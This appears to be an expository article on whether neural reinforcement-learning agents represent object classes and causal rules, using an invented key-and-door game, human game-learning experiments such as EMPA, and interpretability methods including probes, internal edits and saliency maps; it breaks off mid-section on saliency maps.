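# Whether neural agents learn the objects and causal rules of their tasks, and how interpretability tests this

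## What it means for an agent to represent objects and causes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an *agent*, learns by trial and error. The agent observes an environment, such as a video game or a robot's surroundings, and chooses actions in it. Its *policy* is the function that maps its observations, and any memory it keeps, to actions. The designers assign a number, the *reward*, to certain events, such as reaching the end of a level, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy over many attempts to increase the total reward.

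In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units, each computing one number from the numbers in the layer before. The numbers that the units compute for a particular input are the network's *activations*. The network takes the screen as input and outputs a score for each possible action. Training changes the weights, which set how strongly one unit affects the next. Nobody writes the rules of the game into the weights, and a high game score doesn't show how the network achieves it.

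People seem to learn a new game by sorting what they see into kinds and working out how those kinds affect one another. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) takes this view from cognitive science. A network might learn something similar, or it might succeed through correlations that hold only in the training levels. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, is one way to find out which.

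Designers of *model-based* agents supply or train a separate part that predicts the environment, so they know where the model is. *Model-free* algorithms train a policy with no such part, and *Causality in the human niche* (2025) treats them as a prime example of adaptive behaviour without any explicit internal model. Yet *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that researchers have reported what look like maps inside model-free navigation agents. Whether a model-free agent forms a model anyway is an empirical question, but answering it first requires some definitions.

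### Objects, classes and causal models

An object here is a group of variables that belong together. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2024), in *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments*, give the example of the strategy game StarCraft, where each soldier has a health, a position and a current action. An *object class* is a set of objects that behave alike, which the paper defines precisely using two symmetries. First, members of a class change according to the same rule. Second, their effects are interchangeable, so if two enemy creatures of the same class swapped all their attributes, a nearby soldier would still be affected in the same way.

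A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the variables it directly depends on, called its "parents". In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define an *intervention* on such a model as replacing a mechanism with a constant. The variable then no longer depends on its parents, but the mechanisms downstream stay the same.

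Intervening on a variable can give a different result from observing it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example of a clinic with two drugs, called A and B here, and one free parameter, set here to 0.1. Patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give drug A to the oldest fifth and drug B to everyone else. Patients on A recover if they are younger than 0.4, and patients on B recover only if they are younger than 0.3. B looks better in the clinic's records, because 37.5% of the patients on B recovered, while everyone on A was too old to recover. But if every patient were given A, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if every patient were given B. In the usual notation, P(recovery | A) is 0 but P(recovery | do(A)) is 0.4, where "do" marks a value that someone set from outside.

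An agent in a game is better placed to learn causes than a reader of clinic records, because its actions are interventions. But it can intervene only on what its actions affect. If the designers make every key yellow, no amount of play will break the correlation between being a key and being yellow.

### A key, a door and three networks

The examples throughout use an invented game. A wall divides a grid into two rooms, with a locked door in the wall. The agent and a key start in one room, and the goal square is in the other. The agent picks up the key by stepping on it, which removes it from the grid. Pushing against the door opens it if the agent holds a key and otherwise does nothing. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no other reward. Keys can be round, square or star-shaped, but they all work the same way. In all 200 training levels, the key is the only yellow thing.

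Researchers use games very similar to this one. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) describes DoorKey, a task from the MiniGrid suite in which the agent must likewise pick up a key, open a locked door and travel to a goal behind a wall.

Now take three networks that solve all 200 levels in the same number of steps.

The *route network* identifies the level from the pattern of its walls and plays back a stored sequence of moves. It treats the key's square like any other square on the route.

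The *colour network* heads for anything yellow. When nothing on the screen is yellow, it heads for the door and then the goal.

The *key network* recognises keys by shape and has a flag, an internal signal that switches on when the agent picks up a key and then stays on. The agent goes to the key until the flag switches on, then goes to the door.

The first two are plausible. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) notes that agents tend to memorise action sequences when training levels lack variety. In the paper's maze experiment, an agent trained on yellow lines usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

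All three networks conform to the rule "fetch the key, then open the door". Conformity is the weakest of three relations to a rule that *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) adopts from the philosopher Martin Davies. It requires only that behaviour match the rule, and the same behaviour can match several rules. For example, a classifier that tells cats from dogs may conform both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils. The strongest relation is explicit knowledge, in which the system stores a statement of the rule and looks it up. The intermediate relation is what Davies calls tacit knowledge, in which nothing states the rule but an internal structure corresponding to it causes the behaviour. If neural networks have learned rules in any interesting sense, their knowledge of them is probably tacit.

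New levels can distinguish the three networks, though one new level may not be enough. If the key is recoloured blue in a familiar layout, the colour network goes straight to the locked door and gets stuck, while the other two still succeed. Distinguishing those two requires an unfamiliar layout, where the route network fails.

### Four claims of rising strength

"The agent represents keys" could mean at least four things:

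1. Information: an observer can read facts about the key from the agent's activations.
2. Use: the agent's behaviour depends on that information.
3. Class: the same internal code serves every member of the class.
4. Rule: the agent represents how the classes affect one another, here that keys open doors.

The first two follow a division in *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. The lowest level requires only that an internal state carry information. The middle level also requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that later stages could use, and the top level requires that the system actually use it. Different fields require different levels, which explains much of the misunderstanding between them.

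Researchers usually test the information claim with a *probe*, a small model, often just a weighted sum. They train it to predict a fact about the game from the agent's activations, such as whether the agent is holding a key. Accurate predictions on new levels support the claim, while inaccurate ones are only weak evidence against it, because the activations may contain the information in a format the probe cannot decode.

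This claim is weak, because on training-like levels a good enough probe could succeed with all three networks. The route network's activations have to encode how far along the route the agent is, and whether it has the key follows from that. The colour network's activations encode whether any yellow is in view, which in training means that the key is still on the floor. A probe could even succeed on the raw screen by adding up the yellow pixels, since a total of zero means that the agent has the key. For this reason Li and colleagues call an internal model of the world *learned* only if no equally simple function of the raw input yields it, and *emergent* only if no simple function of the output does. In the key game as it stands, "holding a key" is not learned in their sense. Nor would it be in the key-and-door version of MiniGrid in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic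 Environment Generation* (2026), where the agent observes directly whether it has the key. A better test would use levels that start with varying numbers of keys in varying colours, so that a single screen no longer shows whether the agent has one.

A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. Li and colleagues imagine a network whose middle layer has two parts, one containing a model of the world, while the later layers read only the other. No probe on the middle layer would reveal that the later layers ignore the model. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers make an *internal edit*, changing the activations during a run to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. If they switch on the key network's flag at the start of a level, the agent should walk past the key and push at a locked door. If they switch it off after the agent picks up the key, the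 agent should go looking for a key. Unchanged behaviour counts against the claim that the network uses the information, unless a second copy elsewhere in the network takes over.

Damage to almost any part of a network lowers its score, so a lower score is poor evidence about keys in particular. Pushing at a locked door is much harder to explain as damage, because it would have been the right action if the agent had held a key. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes this kind of error in its definition, under which a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and an edit can make the pattern *mis*represent the property, with predictable mistakes. *Representation in large language models* (2025), discussing an earlier version by the philosopher Jacqueline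 Harding, argues that misrepresentation explains nothing on its own and can be dropped from the list. An edit that produces the matching mistake is useful evidence whether or not the definition requires it.

An edit can change an agent's behaviour as predicted without establishing what the edited signal represents. Suppose an experimenter finds the colour network's "yellow in view" signal, labels it "key not yet collected", and switches it off at the start of a level. The agent walks to the locked door, as predicted. The label is still wrong, but the experimenter would discover this only by testing a level with a blue key or a yellow coin. Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem in biology. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and drives the snap at prey, but they still debate what its activity represents.

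The class claim concerns how the network handles the three shapes of key. It could have one flag for all of them, or three separate flags, each with its own connections to the movement units. Both designs would produce the same behaviour in the training levels. Only the first has what Budding, again following Davies, calls a causal common factor, which is a single internal component that mediates every case of a kind. Editing a common factor changes all those cases together, while editing one memorised case changes only that case. An experimenter would therefore work out the edit from runs with round keys and then apply it in levels with square and star keys. If it works there too, that supports a shared code. If it affects only the round-key runs, the network has a separate mechanism for each shape, and the three happen to produce the same behaviour. A flag that came on for any object the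 agent picked up, including coins, would also pass this test, but it would be too broad to count as a code for keys.

The rule claim concerns a fact that links two classes. Yu and colleagues write such facts as arrows between attributes of classes, and each arrow holds for every pair of members. In the key game, one arrow would run from whether the agent has a key to whether a door is open at the next step. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes a scale for animals that fits well here. At the implicit end, an animal associates pressing a button with getting food. At the explicit end, it represents the steps in between, so it can clear the food dispenser when something jams it. Most capuchin monkeys that learned to use a stick to push food out of a tube past a trap did poorly once the experimenters turned the tube over and made the trap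 harmless. They seemed to have learned little more than that inserting the stick brings out the food. Some chimpanzees chose the correct end almost at once across different arrangements of the tube, although researchers dispute whether that shows causal understanding.

A comparable test in the key game is a level where the door is already open and a key lies in a far corner. An agent that merely fetches a key whenever it lacks one will make a pointless detour, while an agent that represents what keys are for could go straight through. Neither result would settle whether the agent represents the rule. An agent that takes the detour might represent the rule but have learned in training to pursue keys for their own sake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies this possibility in a related game where keys are useful only for opening chests. An agent that goes straight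 through might be acting on reflex, since every training run ends with the agent walking through an open door.

Stronger evidence that the agent has learned the rule would be a quantity in its activations that represents "this door will open if pushed". This quantity should depend on the flag, apply to any door, and affect which way the agent goes. If the flag affects movement directly and no such quantity exists, that counts against the agent having learned the rule, however well it plays.

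### Causes in the network and causes in the game

The question of what causes the network's output is easily confused with the question of whether the network represents what causes what in the game.

Every neural network is itself a causal system. Geiger and colleagues treat a network as a causal model, with its units as variables and its weighted sums as mechanisms. A game in which keys open doors also has a causal model, and Bareinboim and colleagues strictly distinguish that model from any model of the game an agent may have. An internal edit is an intervention on the network, so the discovery that flipping an internal flag sends the agent to the door is a finding about how the network works. It would be equally true if the network contained no information about doors opening.

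The key network could work in either of two ways. In the reflex version, the flag feeds the movement units directly, so the agent goes to the key when the flag is off and to the door when it is on. In the model version, the flag feeds a prediction that the door will open, and the agent moves towards the door because the predicted result lets it reach the goal. Both versions carry and use information about the key, and both may do so with one code for all three shapes, but only the model version represents that keys open doors. The reflex version resembles a thermostat, whose sensor switches on the boiler although nothing in the thermostat represents the fact that boilers warm rooms.

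The rule that keys open doors explains the reflex version's wiring, but that does not mean the network represents the rule. Training strengthened the link from flag to door because keys open doors, and this fact affected the network only from outside, through the reward. The same could be said of the route network, whose stored moves also pass over the key before they reach the door.

The confusion matters because much of the experimental evidence about "world models" concerns states. Li and colleagues limit their criteria to whether a network represents the current state of the world, and leave the effects of actions to later work. A network could meet all their conditions for the fact "the agent holds a key" and still be the reflex version. To tell the two versions apart, an experimenter would have to edit the link between key and door while leaving the flag alone, for instance by making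 the network predict that a particular door will stay shut even for an agent with a key. An agent with the model version should then look for another way to the goal. This edit can't be made in the reflex version, which contains no such prediction.

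## Experiments on how people learn new games

Cognitive scientists have tested whether people learn games by working out classes and rules, both in tasks as simple as touching two squares together and in whole video games. One group also built a program that learns games this way and compared its play with people's.

### Learning classes and laws at the same time

Tenenbaum and Niyogi (2003), in *Learning Causal Laws*, tested whether people can learn classes of objects and causal laws when learning each requires knowing the other. For example, people can't learn that keys open doors unless they can tell keys from other things, but if keys and coins look the same, they can only identify a key by seeing that it opens doors.

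Eleven people from the MIT community played with squares on a screen that looked identical except for an arbitrary letter on each. They could pick up a square with the mouse and touch it to another, and sometimes one of the two turned red. Nobody told them that there were two classes of square, called switches and lamps here. Every lamp turned red when it touched any switch, and no other pair did anything.

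The participants began with three squares and got three more in each of six rounds. In every round they rated, from 0 to 10, how likely one of the new squares was to light up, or to light a familiar square, when the two touched. Then they touched the new square once to a different familiar square and repeated the ratings. A participant who has worked out the classes can tell from that one touch which class the new square belongs to. For example, if a switch lights the new square, it is a lamp, so every other switch will light it too and it will never light anything itself.

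In the fifth round the new square was a lamp, and participants saw it light up when it touched a switch. Their average rating that a second switch would light it rose from 5.2 to 8.8, and their rating that the new lamp would light another lamp fell from 4.9 to 1.9. In the first round, the same kind of touch had misled them into raising, from 3.2 to 6.7, their rating that the new lamp would light up when it touched another lamp, as though anything would light it. After three squares they described particular letters, but by the end 9 of the 11 wrote about groups, classes or "lighter-uppers".

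Accuracy levelled off after about twelve squares, and Tenenbaum and Niyogi explain the timing by counting the patterns each hypothesis allows. Under a loose hypothesis, any square may light any other. With *n* squares there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, each of which may or may not work, so this hypothesis allows 2^(*n*(*n* − 1)) patterns. The true law allows only 2^*n* − 1, because the pattern depends only on which squares are switches. If each hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over the patterns it allows, then with three squares the observed pattern has probability 1/7 under the true law and 1/64 under the loose one, which is weak evidence for the true law. With twelve squares the probabilities are 1/4,095 and 1/2^132, so the observed pattern is about 10^36 times more probable under the true law.

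Standard algorithms for learning causal models don't explain this result, because they are given the variables and learn only the links between them. In this task, the learner can't define the useful variable, "a switch touches a lamp", until they have found the classes. The study was small, though, and its law had no exceptions. Tenenbaum and Niyogi report that people had some difficulty when switches lit only some of the lamps. When squares lit each other up, but only in some pairs, people learned the law with great difficulty or not at all.

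### What players know before they start

People often learn causes poorly from correlations alone, even with plenty of data, yet adults and children can also learn a cause from one or a few events. Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2010) attribute the difference to background knowledge, which narrows the possibilities. Players can use a lot of background knowledge in a video game. For example, a player who sees a picture of a key can usually guess what it does.

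To measure how much prior knowledge helps people play a new game, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a platform game and made versions of it that hid different kinds of information from the player. The player had to avoid an enemy and some spikes, pick up a key and reach a door. The researchers recruited a different group of 120 people online for each version and told them to finish as quickly as possible, but didn't explain the goal. The layout and the shortest route were the same in every version.

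| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
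| Filled space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues hidden at once | about 20 | about 40 | about nine times the original |

Nearly everyone who played the original game reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 players did when plain blocks replaced the pictures. The pictures had let players infer a rule that they otherwise had to discover.

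Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions matter even more than knowing what keys and ladders are for. They single out the assumptions that visibly distinct things are worth exploring and that things that look alike behave alike. Their numbers support this ranking, but not by a wide margin. Plain blocks added 2.5 minutes to the original game. Decoys added 3.4 minutes to the plain-block version, which already took 4.3. Making every platform and ladder look different added 2.9 minutes to the version with filled space.

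Two further versions kept the original pictures. Turning the whole game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. The researchers also made a version that hid every visual cue, reversed gravity and scrambled the controls. They had great trouble finishing it themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

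To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning algorithm, with an added bonus for exploring, on similar alterations of a much smaller game, because the full game was too hard for it. On the small game with its normal pictures, people needed about 3,000 actions and the algorithm about 4 million. Plain blocks, decoys and filled space made no significant difference to the algorithm, which suggests that these changes hurt people by keeping them from using what they already knew, and not only by making the game harder to see. But the algorithm needed nearly twice as many actions when no two platforms or ladders looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over the screen and so treats similar-looking things similarly from the start. The averages cover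 only successful runs, so they might not reveal whether a version made the algorithm fail more often.

Background knowledge can also make people play worse. Another small game had a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. 30 people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

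### Writing a game as rules about classes

To turn the psychological account into a working model, researchers need some way of writing down what a player might believe about a game. Many use the *Video Game Description Language* (VGDL), in which a complete game consists of object classes, rules for collisions between them, and conditions for winning and losing. The key game from the previous section would look roughly like this in words:

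- *Objects:* an avatar, which is the object the player controls, and keys, doors, walls and a goal, none of which move by themselves.
- *Interactions:* when the avatar touches a key, the key goes into its inventory. When it touches a wall, it steps back. When it touches a door, it steps back if it has no keys, and the door disappears if it has at least one. When it touches the goal, the goal disappears.
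- *Ending:* the player wins when the number of goals reaches zero.

Every rule refers to classes, so a new level needs only a new map. Apart from the objects' own movements, nothing happens without contact.

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built EMPA (Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent), which learns descriptions of this kind. They call the approach *theory-based reinforcement learning*, where a "theory" is a set of causal rules about objects. EMPA's input is a list of the objects, their locations and the events that occur when they collide, rather than an image.

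EMPA starts with a huge space of possible games. With only ten classes of object, the part of VGDL it uses can express more than 3.6 × 10^37 of them. It scores each candidate description θ by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | θ, the actions taken) × p(θ)

The last factor is the *prior*, the probability of θ before any play, which EMPA sets equal for every description. The other factor on the right, the *likelihood*, is the probability of the observed events if θ were true. It is a product of separate factors for how objects move on their own, what happens in collisions, and whether the game has ended, so EMPA can learn the three kinds of rule separately.

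Movement is the easiest to learn because EMPA can learn it by watching, so it stands still for the first 15 steps of a new game. For example, an object that moves two squares to the right at every step fits a projectile with speed 2 and doesn't fit a random walk.

For collisions, the likelihood is 1 − ε if the rules predict exactly the events that occurred, and a small number ε otherwise.

### One touch, worked by hand

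Suppose the avatar walks into an orange square for the first time. This simplified example has only four possible rules: orange squares block the avatar, kill it, teleport it, or go into its inventory. Each rule starts with a probability of 0.25, and ε is 0.01.

The orange square vanishes and the inventory count goes up by one. The pick-up rule predicts this, so its likelihood is 0.99. Each of the other three rules predicts something that didn't happen, so each has a likelihood of 0.01. The new probability of the pick-up rule is:

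(0.25 × 0.99) / (0.25 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.01) = 0.99 / 1.02 ≈ 0.97

The other three drop to about 0.01 each. If a second orange square behaves the same way, the pick-up rule rises to about 0.9997. A single touch changes the probabilities so much because EMPA assumes that rules have no exceptions and that all members of a class behave alike. In practice, EMPA simplifies collision rules further by keeping only the most probable one for each pair of classes, without storing their probabilities.

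The agent now has an orange square in its inventory but hasn't learned what it's for. Suppose it had already bumped into a purple square and learned that purple squares block the avatar. EMPA tries to produce a collision between every pair of object classes it hasn't yet seen touch, because it can learn the most from those collisions. Whenever the inventory changes, it treats the avatar's collisions as untested again, because their outcomes may now be different. So it touches the purple square again, and the square disappears.

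When a purple square fails to block an avatar that has an orange square, this contradicts the rule that purple squares block the avatar. EMPA keeps the rule but assumes that some condition explains the exception. It adds the smallest condition that would work, so the rule becomes that purple squares block the avatar *if it has no orange squares*. The agent has learned from three collisions that keys open doors, without the words "key" or "door".

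### Planning with the rules

EMPA uses its most probable description as a simulator. It predicts the results of different actions, then the results of further actions from there, and searches for a sequence that wins the game or produces a collision it is trying to observe.

A win may be dozens of moves away, so the planner also rewards partial progress. If the game ends when all the diamonds are gone, a simulated state with one fewer diamond scores higher, and so does a state where the avatar is closer to a diamond. The planner keeps a simulated state only if it contains something new, such as an object in a position it hasn't occupied before in that search. EMPA then carries out the plan and compares each prediction with what happens. It plans again if the avatar isn't where it predicted, or if a dangerous object has turned up nearby in an unexpected place.

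An agent like this has explicit knowledge in Davies's sense, since it stores the rules and looks them up. Once it knew the rules of the key game, it could solve a level where the door is already open, because its simulator would show a route to the goal without the key.

### Ninety games

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, made up of 27 basic games and their variants. Each person played six games, and each game had 20 players. The researchers told players only which keys they could use, that there were several levels, and that they should try to figure out how the game worked. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, and the colours changed from player to player, so nobody could recognise an object by its picture.

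The researchers measured a player's efficiency as the fraction of a game's levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. On this measure, EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on about two-thirds of the games.

The researchers also tested Double DQN (DDQN), a model-free network agent, for up to a million steps per game. It was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, Zelda, the player has to fetch a key and reach an exit while avoiding fast-moving creatures. People and EMPA could finish all the levels within 500 steps, while DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and never won the fifth. Rainbow, a later agent that combines several improvements to the same design, did no better on average.

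EMPA also resembled people in how it played. Both made short, direct trips to particular objects, first to find out what they did and later to use them. Both touched deadly objects only a handful of times, while DDQN typically did so hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them. Unlike people, EMPA sometimes kept looking for new ways to win after it had found one, because it had no built-in knowledge that games usually have only one. EMPA also had more time to choose its moves, because its games waited for each move, within a limit of 24 hours per game, while the human players' games kept running.

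The gap between EMPA and the networks is less informative than it looks. People usually finished these games within 1,000 actions, when DDQN and Rainbow are still moving mostly at random. Tsividis and colleagues say that this slowness is unsurprising and that they don't consider the networks serious models of how people learn. Slow learning is also weak evidence about what a network represents once it has learned. A network that needed a million steps to learn that keys open doors could still represent that rule at the end of training.

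The researchers then removed parts of EMPA. When they replaced its exploration with random moves, it failed badly on games that require a long sequence of steps before any reward. Without credit for partial progress, or when the planner no longer discarded repetitive states, EMPA couldn't win a single level of some games. Overall, the weakened versions failed about as often as DDQN.

None of these versions removed the object classes or the rules, so the experiment doesn't measure how much they contribute. The versions with a weakened planner kept the same machinery for learning rules but failed. This is a reason for caution about judging an agent's knowledge by its score, since an agent may know how a game works and still do badly because it can't find a plan.

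### Brain activity when the rules change

If people revise rules about classes as they play, their brain activity should be distinctive when they do so. EMPA's record can be used to predict these moments, because it shows when each new event should change a learner's beliefs. Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity.

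*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the data, which other groups have since reused. Thirty-two adults each learned six VGDL games inside the scanner. Every game had nine levels, and players spent one minute on each, restarting it whenever they won or lost. Later levels introduced new interactions, so players had to keep revising their beliefs.

Tomov and colleagues found evidence that prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, represents the current rules. Signals of rule revision appeared there, in occipital cortex, which processes vision, and in the fusiform gyrus, which helps to recognise objects. During revisions, the representation of the rules briefly became stronger, and information seemed to flow from the prefrontal regions to the two areas further back. The researchers suggest that prefrontal cortex uses the rules to predict what the player will see,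 visual areas compare the prediction with what appears, and a mismatch triggers a revision.

A probe gives the same kind of evidence about a neural network. It shows that brain activity carries information related to the rules, but nobody altered that activity to see whether the player's behaviour would change to match. Rule revisions also tend to happen when something unexpected appears on the screen, so an analysis has to separate revision from surprise. EMPA's record makes this possible in principle, since it includes one signal for failed predictions and others for rule changes.

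Showing that the brain's rules resemble EMPA's in particular is harder. Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models*, reanalysed the same scans by using various models to predict activity across the whole cortex. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.013 for EMPA, 0.005 for DDQN and 0.029 for a model trained on images and text. All three correlations are tiny, and the comparison put EMPA at a disadvantage. The researchers represented it by eight signals, mostly about surprise and revision, which leave out the content of the rules. They also averaged over the entire cortex, although Tomov and colleagues had found their effects in particular regions.

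*Human-like learning in reasoning models*, by Botos, Kumar and colleagues, found that a language model trained to reason step by step predicted activity in brain regions previously linked to theory-based reasoning about ten times better than either model-free agents or Bayesian model-based ones. Cross and colleagues scanned people playing Atari games and found that the middle layers of a deep Q-network, the type of model-free agent on which DDQN is based, matched activity in visual and parietal areas. So the scans support the claim that people's brains track something like rules and their revision, but they don't establish that brains do this the way EMPA does.

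### Did EMPA have most of the answer already?

The 90 games are written in VGDL, and EMPA's designers gave it hypotheses in the same language, so the true rules, or something very close to them, were nearly always among the possibilities it considered. The designers also told EMPA which object was the avatar and which were walls, and limited it to fourteen kinds of collision effect. In *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors*, Jaiswal and Srivastava (2024) argue that methods needing such a detailed model in advance have serious practical limitations.

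Their alternative starts with five broad categories: the agent itself, static objects, good moving objects, bad moving objects, and things the agent fires. A simple model-free algorithm then learns how to act on them. In a version of Space Invaders, their agent reached the maximum score, and a standard deep Q-network reached about half of it. When the researchers changed the objects' colours and sizes, their agent kept its perfect score, while the network fell to 31% of the maximum. But their agent dropped to 42% when they changed the enemies' positions. It also started with an advantage, because the researchers supplied a list of detected objects and designed a separate summary of the screen for each game.

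Tsividis and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they intended EMPA to model an adult learning a new game, who already expects to find objects, agents and goals, rather than a learner that starts from nothing. They add that the same Bayesian method could learn to identify the avatar and the walls, but would need more computation. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the approach would work in environments that fit its hypotheses less well.

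That seems a good defence of EMPA as a model of learning, but it leaves out the sorting problem that Tenenbaum and Niyogi studied. In the 90 games, an object's colour identifies its class, so EMPA doesn't have to discover that two different-looking things are the same kind, or that two identical-looking things aren't. Given round, square and star-shaped keys, it would presumably treat them as three classes and have to touch one of each. People in the experiment with the switches and lamps worked out the classes from the objects' behaviour alone.

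Agents with different designs can closely match human play, so a close match isn't conclusive evidence either. In *Reason to Play*, EMPA took about as many steps as people to first win a level, but seven of the eight language models came closer to the human count.

### A lifetime of experience

The participants were adults with decades of experience with objects, and most had probably played video games before. Their speed may therefore reflect what they already knew more than how they learn. Dubey and colleagues' results support this objection, since hiding what the pictures normally reveal increased the time needed to finish a game from under two minutes to about twenty. Many players quit that version before the end, so the twenty-minute figure probably understates its difficulty.

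The coloured blocks in the 90 games partly answer the objection, because players couldn't recognise a key or a monster and still learned most games within a few minutes. But players could still use their most general knowledge. Each object stood out from the background, and all members of a class had the same colour. Dubey and colleagues found these two conditions most important, and EMPA relies on them too. The experiments are therefore consistent about what a fast learner needs to assume, but they don't show where people got the assumptions.

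Some of the knowledge that helps adult players appears very early in life. Dubey and colleagues point to studies in which babies of about two months expect objects to move as connected wholes, and babies of three to five months begin to group things by similarity. Children learn to recognise particular objects quickly only at around 18 to 24 months. This order roughly matches how much each kind of knowledge helped the adult players, but both rankings are short, so the match is only suggestive.

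Whether a given assumption comes from evolution or experience is a separate question. Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum treat intuitive theories as something a learner could write in a "language of thought" built from logic and probability. On a view like theirs, even the general principles of causal reasoning might be learnable from evidence. Tsividis and colleagues also leave open whether a machine could learn EMPA's assumptions from experience, or whether its designers would do better to build them in. The human results don't rule out a neural network that learns to represent tasks in terms of objects and rules after enough training.

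### Habits

People don't always work from rules. In *Model-based action planning involves cortico-cerebellar and basal ganglia networks*, Fermin, Yoshida and colleagues (2016) distinguish three ways of choosing an action: exploring to find out which actions work, simulating the future with an internal model, and repeating a sequence of movements that worked before. They found different patterns of brain activity under conditions that encouraged each strategy. Exploration, for example, was associated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum, while planning involved the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and dorsomedial striatum. The strategies can also overlap. In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) found signs of model-based planning even in brain signals that researchers usually associate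 with model-free learning.

Defenders of the theory-based account can answer that it describes the first few minutes of an unfamiliar game, before the player has formed any habits. That reply is fair for the 90 games, which most people finished quickly. But it also limits the account, which explains much less about someone who has played the same level a hundred times.

Even beginners don't always learn a game's rules. Many people who played the platform game with every visual cue hidden said they could finish it only by memorising it. When they couldn't see the objects, they played roughly as the route network does in the key game.

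## Saliency maps and the experiments that checked them

A *saliency map* shows which parts of a game's screen affect a network's output. It is usually a heat map laid over the screen, and the brighter a patch is, the more the output changes when those pixels change.

### Three ways to compute a map

This output is usually the agent's scores for its possible actions or its estimate of the situation's *value*, meaning the total future reward. A deep Q-network combines the two, because its output *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* when the screen is *s* and then playing on as usual.

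*Gradient saliency*, or Jacobian saliency, measures how sensitive an output *f* is to a tiny change in each pixel *i*:

saliency(*i*) = |∂*f*(*s*) / ∂*s*ᵢ|

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, that pixel's saliency is 2. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought saliency maps from image classifiers to game-playing agents. Saliency is quick to compute, but it measures only the effect of tiny changes, which may not match anything that can happen in the game.

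*Perturbation saliency* removes information from a small region instead. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur the screen around one point:

*I*′ = *I* ⊙ (1 − *M*) + *A* ⊙ *M*

Here *I* is the original screen, *A* is a blurred copy, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask *M* is largest at the chosen point and fades towards 0 around it. The saliency of the point is half the sum of the squared changes in the action scores π:

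*S* = ½ ‖π(*I*) − π(*I*′)‖²

They repeat this at every fifth pixel and fill in the gaps.

*Object saliency* treats each object as a unit. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, find the objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures. They then paint over one object *O* with the background colour, which gives a new screen *s*_*O*:

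saliency(*O*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*_*O*, *a*)

Suppose an agent in the key game is about to step towards the key. Its score for that step is 0.9, or 0.6 with the key painted over, so the key's saliency is 0.3. The key network could produce this result, and so could the colour network, because painting over the key also removes the only yellow thing on the screen. For the route network, the key's saliency would be near zero, since that network uses only the walls. We could therefore use an object map to identify the route network, but not to tell the other two apart.

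### Why a bright patch is tempting

When a saliency map highlights a ball, it shows only that the agent's output depends on those pixels. This doesn't establish that the agent "sees the ball", even if the agent then moves to meet it. The network might be using the ball's white color, its motion, or its arrival at the same spot at the same moment in every game.

Published descriptions of saliency maps often claim more than the maps show. Wang and colleagues write that part of their network for the racing game Enduro learned to pay attention to the road. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) interprets bright regions around a monster and some medical kits as a sign of reasonable learning.

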